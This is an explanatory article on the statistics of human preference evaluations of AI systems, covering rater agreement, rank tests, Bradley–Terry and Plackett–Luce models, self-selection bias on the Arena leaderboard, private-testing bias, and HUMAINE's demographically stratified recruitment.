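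Hopkins and colleagues expected raters to agree most on whether an output followed the prompt and least on visual appeal, and they report consistently higher agreement on following the prompt. Raters' comments also support this expectation. One advertising image received usability scores from 2 to 5, and one rater called it "editorial and stylish" while another thought it looked cheap. A rater of desktop apps described choosing by "personal opinion and taste".

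Inconsistent rating could also explain these results. Whether an image is visually appealing is a vaguer question than whether it contains what the prompt asked for, so raters may answer it less consistently. The comments show that raters could give reasons for their scores, but not that they would give the same scores a week later. Showing each rater some outputs twice would test this, because someone with a stable taste should repeat their earlier choices even when they differ from other people's.

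The pairwise votes offer another check, because random choices often produce circular preferences. With four outputs, the six votes can come out in 64 ways, of which 24 form a consistent order. A rater who voted at random would therefore be consistent only 37.5% of the time. A much higher rate would show that raters weren't simply guessing, though not that their preferences would stay the same over time.

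For brand images in ideation, the image model Gemini 3 won the most tournaments, 16 of 42, but only 49% of its pairwise votes. (The paper labels the share of tournaments as a pairwise win rate, but the four models' shares add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of first places.) In the other 26 tournaments, Gemini 3 won only about 18% of its votes, so it usually came last or next to last. It seems more likely that the model did well on some prompts and badly on others than that designers were divided over its style. Its alpha was 0.59, one of the highest in the study, so raters largely agreed about which of its outputs were good.

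The company behind the benchmark also has a commercial interest in the value of professional taste. Contra Labs' *Creative Human Data*, a web page for AI companies, advertises rankings and feedback from the network's professionals as "expert input, not crowd labor". This interest is a reason to test the argument with repeated judgments, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The same test with different blocks

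| Study | Block | Number of blocks | What the analysis can generalise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | Probably one rater's work on one prompt | 24 to 42 per test | Neither new raters nor new prompts reliably |
| Park and colleagues | Triplet of poems | 40 | Similar poems, judged by the same five readers |
| Liu and colleagues | Participant | 10 | Similar students, judging the same eight patterns |
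| Guan and colleagues | No Friedman test, but papers would fit | 106 | Similar papers, judged by the same nine experts |

The number of blocks is therefore a poor guide to which study has the strongest evidence. The document map study has the fewest blocks, but only its published test directly addresses whether other people would share the preference. The poetry study has four times as many blocks because it used 40 triplets. Adding more triplets would lower its p-value, but the preferences would still come from only five readers.

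Values of $W$ are not comparable across these studies. The 0.98 for explanations measures agreement on averages over eight patterns, while the values for designers probably measure agreement on rankings of individual outputs. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Agreeing that a full explanation is more helpful than a list of keywords is easier than agreeing on the best of four leading image generators.

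### Who the raters represent

None of the four panels was a random sample of a wider population. According to *Human Creativity Benchmark*, Contra's web page about the project, only verified professionals on the company's network can take part. Contra claims the network has more than a million members, but the researchers selected 28 of them by skill, so the results may not represent the rest. The results are even less likely to represent designers who work for agencies or the customers the advertisements are aimed at.

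How much the raters' background matters depends on the claim. Published researchers are suitable judges of scientific figures because they read and draw them. Literature students can reasonably judge whether a poem reads like the work of a Korean poet, but they may notice things that ordinary readers miss. Liu and colleagues designed CAPE for analysts and researchers who explore collections of documents, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond technically experienced users. Recruiting another hundred people from the same mailing list would give a more precise estimate of those students' preferences, but it wouldn't show whether a news analyst without a computing background would agree.

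## Votes from self-selected volunteers

Some researchers put the outputs on a public website, where anyone can vote, rather than recruit a panel. The largest such site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which has collected tens of millions of votes. Its voters chose to take part, so they are a self-selected sample rather than a random one.

### How Arena works

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its current name in 2026, when it expanded beyond language models, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*.

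*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of Arena's voters, describes the voting procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it has chosen, side by side and labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Visitors may vote as often as they like, but the site counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous.

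By mid-2026, Arena had more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly visitors, according to its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Voting is free, but Arena sells detailed analyses of the results to businesses, including AI companies whose models it ranks. Annualised revenue from this service has reached $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

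Smaller sites work in a similar way and also depend on whoever decides to visit. The French government runs compar:IA, and 3D Arena compares systems that generate three-dimensional objects.

### Why the Friedman test doesn't fit

Votes on Arena don't form the complete blocks that the Friedman test needs. Chen and colleagues used a public log of 1,795,852 votes on 129 models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The log contains 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of 3.7 votes per identifier. A voter would need to cast 8,256 votes to compare every pair of the 129 models once.

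Durbin's test isn't suitable because pairs of models aren't compared equally often. Arena shows some models more than others, adds new ones and retires old ones. The log includes 106 models whose versions never changed, and only 2,231 of their 5,565 possible pairs were ever compared. Prompts can't serve as blocks either, because visitors write their own and rarely judge the same item.

Votes are also unevenly spread among voters. On pairs of unchanged models, the most active 1% of voter identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes, averaging dozens each, while the rest averaged two or three. The identifiers come from network addresses, so people in the same office may share one, and one person may have several.

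### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena turns these scattered votes into a ranking with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

Software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling all of them leaves every probability the same. Arena reports scores on a scale like chess Elo ratings. A lead of $\Delta$ points gives a winning chance of $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$, so a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning and a 400-point lead gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

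Suppose system A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 70 of 100 against C, but voters never compare A with C. A is 60/40 = 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 70/30 = 2.33 times as strong as C. A is therefore 3.5 times as strong as C, so the model predicts that A would win 3.5/4.5, or 78%, of votes against C. In points, A is 70 above B, and B is 147 above C.

Now suppose A and C do meet 100 times, and A wins only 60. No set of strengths fits all three results, so the model has to compromise:

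| Pair | Actual votes for the first system | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 53% |
| B and C | 70% | 63% |
| A and C | 60% | 67% |

A's lead over B has fallen from 70 points to 24, although nobody cast any more votes comparing the two. As with mean ranks, the gap between two systems depends on which other systems are included.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) lists three assumptions behind the ranking. The votes must be a representative sample of comparisons, preferences must not be circular, and a chain of comparisons must connect all the systems. If no chain connects two groups of systems, the votes contain no information about the gap between the groups.

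The original model does not allow for ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and an ordinary win as two wins. Chen and colleagues treat "both are bad" as a tie in their own ratings, so a tie between two excellent answers can affect the scores in the same way as a tie between two useless ones.

### The version for full rankings

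The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to rankings of three or more systems. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best system, then the best of those left, and so on. For three systems,

$$P(A,B,C)=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\pi_C}\times\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_B+\pi_C}.$$

With two systems, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

For the ten raters in the Friedman example, the best-fitting strengths are 0.664 for A, 0.242 for B and 0.094 for C. The model gives the order A, B, C a probability of $0.664\times0.242/0.336$, or 48%, and four of the ten raters chose that order. The model predicts that 73% of raters prefer A to B and 88% prefer A to C, close to the seven and nine out of ten who did.

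Unlike the Friedman test, the Plackett–Luce model can combine rankings of different subsets of systems, so it suits a study in which each rater sees four of twelve outputs. It also estimates how far apart the systems are. But it assumes that rankings are independent, so treating eight rankings from the same rater as separate observations is still pseudo-replication.

The model also assumes that adding a system doesn't change the relative chances of the others, which is doubtful when some systems are near-copies. In the example, B has a 24% chance of coming first. If an exact copy of A is added, the model lowers that to 15%, because A and its copy each have a strength of 0.664. But a rater who prefers B to A would also prefer B to the copy, so B should keep about the same share of first places.

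### Near-ties at the top

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a Chinese technology news site, reproduces Arena's scores for text answers from 23 to 29 November 2026. The last column below is calculated from the scores:

| Rank | Model | Score and margin | Votes | First-placed model's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
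| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

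The leader is 7 points ahead of the second model, but the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so the votes don't establish which is better. Detecting a preference of 51 to 49 would take almost 20,000 direct votes, by the formula for one vote per rater. The leader is very probably ahead of the tenth model, but would win only about 54 of every 100 votes against it.

Ranks 5 to 10 lie within 6 points of each other. In the previous week's scores from IT之家, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh and Claude Opus 4.6 eighth. They swapped places when Fable's score fell by one point. The ranks alone would show this as a change, although one point is far smaller than the margins of error.

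The ranking also depends on the task. On Arena's separate board for building web pages, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth, though Fable was run at a different effort setting.

The margins mostly reflect the number of votes. If a model meets equally strong opponents in $n$ independent votes without ties, its 95% margin is about $680/\sqrt{n}$ points. This formula gives 10 points for the leader and 4 for the second model, close to the published 10 and 5. The margins indicate how much a score might change if similar visitors voted again on similar prompts. They don't account for differences between Arena's visitors and other people.

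### Why more volunteers don't remove the bias

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, described that difference with an identity. For any sample from a population,

$$\text{sample average}-\text{population average}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and the answer. This correlation is close to zero in a random sample, because chance alone decides who takes part, but it may not be when people volunteer.

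Suppose 1% of a population votes and $\rho$ is 0.05. The square root is then 9.95, so the error is $0.05\times9.95$, or about half a standard deviation. A random sample of $m$ people typically has an error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m=\frac{f}{(1-f)\rho^2}=\frac{0.01}{0.99\times0.0025}\approx4.$$

The volunteers' average is therefore about as accurate as the average of four people drawn at random, whether the 1% consists of a thousand people or a million.

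A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but it isn't when only 1% of people take part. The table shows what it means if the population is evenly split between systems A and B:

| Share of A's supporters who vote | Share of B's supporters who vote | Correlation | Result for A | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 75% | 4 |
| 1.05% | 0.95% | 0.005 | 52.5% | about 400 |

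The second row resembles Meng's example, a survey of the 2016 US presidential election. Meng calculated that answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

Suppose the team in the first row advertises more widely and doubles participation, to 3% of A's supporters and 1% of B's. It gets twice as many votes, but A still receives 75% of them. The correlation rises to 0.07, which cancels the benefit of the larger sample. The usual 95% interval runs from about 74% to 76% with 10,000 votes and is narrower with 20,000, but the true value is 50%. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

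Election surveys show the same effect. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares survey estimates for each state with the actual votes in the 2024 US election. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors were no larger than chance would explain, but in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, the errors in Donald Trump's share reached more than ten standard deviations.

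Researchers can measure the correlation in such cases because they know the true result. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how other researchers did this for surveys on COVID-19 vaccination by comparing them with official records. Nobody has a record of which AI answers the whole population prefers, so the correlation for Arena is unknown. It could be tiny, but researchers can't tell from the votes alone, however many there are.

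Arena tells its visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". More votes do make it more reliable, if reliable means that collecting votes again would give similar scores. But more votes from the same sort of people don't make it more representative unless the voters eventually include most of the population.

### When selection can change the order

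Self-selected votes can still identify the better-liked system when the preference is strong. In Meng's identity, the error is also proportional to $\sigma$, which is small when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 95% of people prefer A, and B's supporters are three times as likely to vote, A still gets 86% of the votes. With the same bias, B wrongly wins only if between 50% and 75% of people prefer A.

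A researcher can check how vulnerable a result is to self-selection by calculating how strong the selection would have to be to reverse it. If model A gets 75% of the votes against model B, people who prefer A would have to be three times as likely to vote as people who prefer B for the population to be evenly split. For the top two models on Arena in November 2026, a difference of about 4% in the likelihood of voting would be enough. Arena is therefore much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the leaders.

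Self-selection matters less to a company that only wants to know what Arena's visitors like, though frequent voters still influence the rankings more than occasional ones.

### Friends, students and followers

Suppose a study recruits 20 people through the researchers' social media accounts. The population is evenly split between A and B, but followers who prefer A are three times as likely to respond as those who prefer B. For the sign test to show a significant preference for A, 15 of the 20 votes must favour it, which will happen 62% of the time. With 100 recruits, the study will wrongly find a preference for A more than 99% of the time.

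Such a correlation can arise in several ways. People may follow a researcher because they share an interest in a style of image or writing. Friends may recognise the researcher's own system and want it to do well. Students in one department have learned similar standards, and this may have been true of the computing students who judged the document map explanations. The wording of an invitation can also attract people with a particular opinion. For example, "Help us test our new music generator" may appeal mostly to people who already like AI music.

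Some convenience samples are only slightly biased. Students asked which of two synthetic voices is easier to understand may answer much like other people of the same age with similar hearing. Bias is a greater concern when they are asked which poem is more moving. A researcher can get some evidence of bias by recruiting through several unrelated channels and comparing the results. Agreement between followers, students and strangers is reassuring, though all three groups may still differ from people who never answer such requests.

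Rank tests and ordinal regression do not correct for self-selection, because they analyse only the answers of people who took part. Stratified recruitment, which reserves places for people from different groups, can reduce the problem. At a minimum, a paper should state where the raters came from, what the invitation said and how many people declined, and should describe the result as the preference of those raters.

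### Stable preferences but rising standards

Even the same volunteers may change their standards over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

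Relative preferences were more stable. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that chose a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the year as a whole, the 95% interval allows a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction. Visitors rejected both answers much more often over the same period, an increase of about 14 points. It is less clear whether preferences were stable in 2023, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models.

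One explanation for the rise in "both are bad" votes is that Arena attracted more critical people over time, but individual voters also became more critical. Among 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of these votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each additional month.

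Chen and colleagues also tested other explanations. Harder prompts could make the same models do worse, but the rise was 1.30 points a month even for easy English prompts with a single question. The rise also remained when they compared votes only with others from the same period between website changes. But the log has no prompt text, so they could control only for labels such as language and difficulty. The voters who returned for months are also a self-selected subset of the volunteers.

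People's standards may have risen as AI improved. The average model on Arena gained 245 rating points over the period, enough to win about 78% of votes against its predecessors, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). The data can't show whether voters wanted better answers or had become better at noticing flaws.

If a system scores 3.8 this year and an older one scored 4.0 last year, the newer one may still be better, because the raters' standards may have changed. To correct for this, a team can include the older system in the new study as a fixed reference. In Chen and colleagues' data, using other unchanged models as a reference reduced the average monthly drift from 1.40 points to 0.19. Comparing outputs side by side also avoids most of the problem.

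The study also shows that votes can be related even when they come from different people. The standard error of the main trend was 0.07 when the analysis allowed only for votes on the same pair to be related, and 0.18 when it also allowed for events that affected all votes in the same week.

### Two votes that changed first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its top model. Trying every combination of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to check the result.

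In a set of 57,477 Arena votes from the time of GPT-4, removing two votes (0.003%) was enough for one version of GPT-4 to overtake another in the ranking. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect because a system with a predicted 95% chance of winning falls 0.95 wins below expectation when it loses, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

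Huang and colleagues chose the two votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would rarely matter. The result mainly confirms that the top two models were almost tied, not that two careless visitors usually decide the ranking. In basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games (0.016%) also changed the top team.

MT-bench, a smaller set of expert votes on 80 prepared questions, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions made the difference. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the researchers also found that rankings are more robust when scores are further apart, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

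Public voting sites are also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation by people who want a particular model to win.

### Private testing and unequal exposure

AI companies can influence a leaderboard without casting any votes. Singh and colleagues found that Arena allowed companies to test several anonymous versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

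The best of several scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of $s$, the best of ten scores is on average $1.54s$ too high, and the best of 50 is $2.25s$ too high. To demonstrate the problem, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

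Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so they weren't substantially different. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that published only the higher score would still have benefited from a gap that was pure chance.

Singh and colleagues and Arena also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions were assumed to differ, and puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. With that many votes, $s$ is about 6 points, so the formula gives roughly 14, and a little less once ties are included. Arena's estimate therefore seems realistic for versions of equal quality. If the versions differ in quality, part of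 the gain comes from choosing a better model, which isn't bias.

Arena also points out that the bias shrinks as new votes are added. If the published version gets another 3,000 votes and the score uses all 6,000, an 11-point bias falls to about 5.5. Even so, 11 points is more than the gap between the top two models in November 2026. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), companies can still test several versions privately, but Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release.

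Singh and colleagues' other main complaint is that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for a model from the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. According to its 2026 policy, Arena also reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores.

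Reweighting can correct for how often models are compared, but not for what companies learn from the comparisons. A company whose models appear more often receives more of the visitors' prompts and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. As Arena notes, an AI judge scored that test, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change. It does suggest that training on Arena data can make a model better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask, and the gains on other tasks were limited.

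Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. Arena earns money from AI companies. Singh and colleagues call the testing policy undisclosed, while Arena says it had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. Either way, a score chosen from many is less reliable than a score from a single test, so a leaderboard should show how many versions a company tried.

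## Recruited samples matched to a population

A team can recruit raters whose mix of ages and other traits matches that of a population, instead of relying on volunteers. In stratified recruitment, the team divides the population into groups (strata) and reserves places for each. In post-stratification, it weights the answers afterwards so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

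### How weighting can reverse a result

Suppose 1,000 people choose between systems A and B. Of these, 800 are under 40, but the census shows that only 45% of adults are (all figures are invented):

| Age group | Raters | Prefer A | Share of population | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 800 | 480 (60%) | 45% | 0.56 |
| 40 and over | 200 | 60 (30%) | 55% | 2.75 |

A wins the unweighted vote with 54%. In the sample, 80% of voters belong to a group that gives A 60% of its votes, and the other 20% belong to a group that gives A 30%. These groups make up 45% and 55% of the population. Each vote is weighted by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The weighted result for A is $0.45\times60\%+0.55\times30\%=43.5\%$, so B wins.

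Weighting makes the result less precise because the estimate for more than half the population comes from 200 people. The 95% margin of error is 3.8 percentage points, but it would have been 2.9 points if the team had recruited 450 younger and 550 older people. It is therefore better to recruit in the right proportions and use weights to correct small gaps.

Weighting also assumes that the raters in each group resemble the rest of that group. Suppose 20% of older people use chatbots regularly, and 70% of these users prefer A, compared with 20% of other older people. Overall, 30% of older people prefer A. But if half the older raters are regular users, 45% of the older raters will prefer A, and the weighted result will be 52%, wrongly favouring A even though the ages match the census. The team could also weight by chatbot use, but only if it asked raters how often they use chatbots and knew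 how common regular use is in the population.

### How HUMAINE recruited and questioned people

HUMAINE, an evaluation of chatbots, uses both stratified recruitment and post-stratification. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report its results for 28 models in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies, and paid them £9 an hour.

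The 22 strata are three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Each stratum combines a country with one other trait, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three strata and could take part once for each.

Participants chose their own topic, and every message they wrote went to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they said which model was better, or declared a tie, on five questions:

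- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model handled the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

Sending both models the same messages makes the comparison fairer, but a follow-up question about one model's answer may make little sense as a reply to the other's.

The paper reports 119,890 judgments. At five answers per comparison, that is 23,978 comparisons, barely more than one per participant, so pseudo-replication is a much smaller problem than in panels where a few people judge everything. It may matter more as the project grows. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, the data covered 51 models by June 2026, and 9,681 of the 23,707 participants had made at least two comparisons. The published statistical model has no term for individual raters.

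The five answers from one comparison aren't independent either. Prolific found that a single factor, roughly how much more someone liked one model than the other, explained 65% of the variation in the answers.

### A model with ties and group preferences

Because each comparison covers only two of the 28 models, Petrova and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. If model $i$ has an advantage of $\eta$ over model $j$, then

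$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}.$$

The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are, and each question has its own. If equally good models tie 10% of the time, $\nu$ is 0.22, and if they tie 65% of the time, it is 3.7. An advantage of 0.3 then gives these results:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu=0.22$ | 58% | 10% | 32% |
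| $\nu=3.7$ | 23% | 64% | 13% |

In both cases, the better model wins 65% of the comparisons that have a winner.

The advantage also depends on who is judging:

$$\eta=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}(u_i-u_j).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's general strength, and $u_i$ is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The statistical model is hierarchical, so it also estimates how much these adjustments vary. It pulls adjustments based on little data towards zero, so that a few unusual votes don't create a large difference between groups.

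Petrova and colleagues estimate the whole population's preferences by averaging the adjustments, weighted by census shares. Neither country's census records party support, so the political shares must come from another source.

Adding the adjustments assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's ethnicity or politics. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates and found that combinations of traits explained 7% to 50% of the variation between groups. Chance may account for part of this, because some groups were very small, with 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK. The check is also indirect, because tie rates don't show which model people prefer.

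### Which groups disagreed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank. This difference was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

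Some of these shifts would occur by chance even if every group had the same tastes. Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, which gives a model's win rate a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The hierarchical model reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Comparing the shifts with those between random groups of the same size would show how much is due to chance. But the strata are similar in size, so chance doesn't readily explain why the shift was about twice as large for age as for the other traits.

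Ties made up 65% of answers about trust, ethics and safety but only 10% of answers about the overall winner. An AI classifier labelled 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, so many participants probably never saw a model handle a difficult ethical question, and the high rate of ties doesn't show that the models are equally safe. Ties on the overall winner rose with age, from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest.

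Rankings also varied by question. Grok 3 came second for task performance but eighth for communication style. The paper names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on communication style in one place and DeepSeek V3 in another.

In its later report, Prolific calls demographics a weak explanation of individual differences. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judge, such as whether they let one quality decide or weigh several. But small differences between demographic groups can change the order of models that are nearly tied. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer model X to model Y, in groups of equal size. Age explains only 1% of the variation in their votes, but the two groups rank the models in opposite orders.

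Newer models have less certain ranks. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that about 1,100 comparisons are enough to place a model in a tier but not to fix its exact rank. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, entered 27th of 54, but Bhatia advises reading this as somewhere in the twenties.

### What matching doesn't correct

Like Arena's voters, Prolific's members are self-selected. People who earn money from online studies may be more comfortable with software than others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. HUMAINE's weights don't correct for any such difference, or for gender, education or income.

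Surveys on other subjects show that matching a population's demographics does not guarantee accuracy. Pew Research Center found that how closely an online sample matched the population's demographics did not strongly predict its accuracy. In *The Accuracy of Measurements*, panels that people had chosen to join were less accurate than random samples, even after demographic weighting. The pollster Gary Langer (2026) quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that researchers should avoid calling such panels representative.

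Some evidence supports matching. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covers 13,053 people, reports that samples with demographic quotas were more representative on other measures too, including attitudes. However, their members often answered less carefully.

HUMAINE therefore supports conclusions about Prolific members in two countries, adjusted for three traits. This is still better than a website where the voters' ages are unknown. All three authors work for Prolific, which benefits if AI companies decide they need recruited samples. The authors have released the data, so other researchers can check the analysis.

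### Do paid raters answer for themselves?

Paid raters can ask a chatbot to answer for them, in which case the study measures an AI's preferences instead of a person's. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with records of 712,930 study submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions.

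At that rate, AI help could change the result only when two systems are nearly tied. Even if every AI-assisted vote favoured the same system, an even split would become 50.5 to 49.5. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots and the researchers didn't have those histories. It could also be lower across Prolific as a whole, since the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

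Prolific's safeguards would miss much of this AI use. Its detector checks only open-ended text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers also paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 made under instructions that clearly banned AI.

The choice of platform matters much more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and suspected AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used AI. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, they found no suspected cases, but zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

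Some accounts may have no person behind them. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. They detected automated respondents at rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on the other platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. On the seven platforms it covers, 6% to 41% of participants failed AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

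The two studies used different tests. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study with the lower figures, by Gordon and colleagues, and built the study's detector. Outside researchers can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't made it available to them. Gordon also co-wrote the HUMAINE paper.

Attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", catch people who don't read the questions. In the comparison of nine samples, two early checks improved the quality of answers without making the sample less representative. But attention checks are little use against AI, which can pass nearly all conventional quality checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026). Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding open-ended attention checks. *The Collection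 of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) suggests running a short preliminary study and inviting back only the people who gave high-quality answers. A team that does this should check that it hasn't excluded more people from some groups than from others.

HUMAINE used an AI model to flag low-effort messages and removed participants after three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. This check covered the conversations, so it wouldn't catch someone who chatted properly and then answered the five questions at random. Repeating some comparisons would help detect random answers.

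### When groups disagree

If different groups can use different systems, the simplest solution is to report each group's preferences separately. A company whose customers are mostly under 35 needs the result for that age group more than a national average.

Reporting results separately for each group requires many raters, because each group then needs the 194 raters required to detect a 60 to 40 preference. Showing that two groups differ takes even more. If 60% of one group and 50% of another prefer system A, a study needs nearly 400 raters in each group for 80% power to detect the difference. A significant preference in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

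Sometimes a team has to choose one system for everyone, and there may be no order that a majority supports. Suppose 100 raters rank three systems:

| Order, best to worst | Raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| B, C, A | 30 |
| C, A, B | 30 |
| C, B, A | 10 |

Sixty raters prefer A to B, 60 prefer B to C, and 70 prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of preferences over three options produce one. The share in real studies may differ, because real preferences aren't spread evenly over all possible mixes.

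C has the most pairwise wins, 110 out of a possible 200, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks it first. However, 60 of the 100 raters prefer B to C.

### Maximal lotteries

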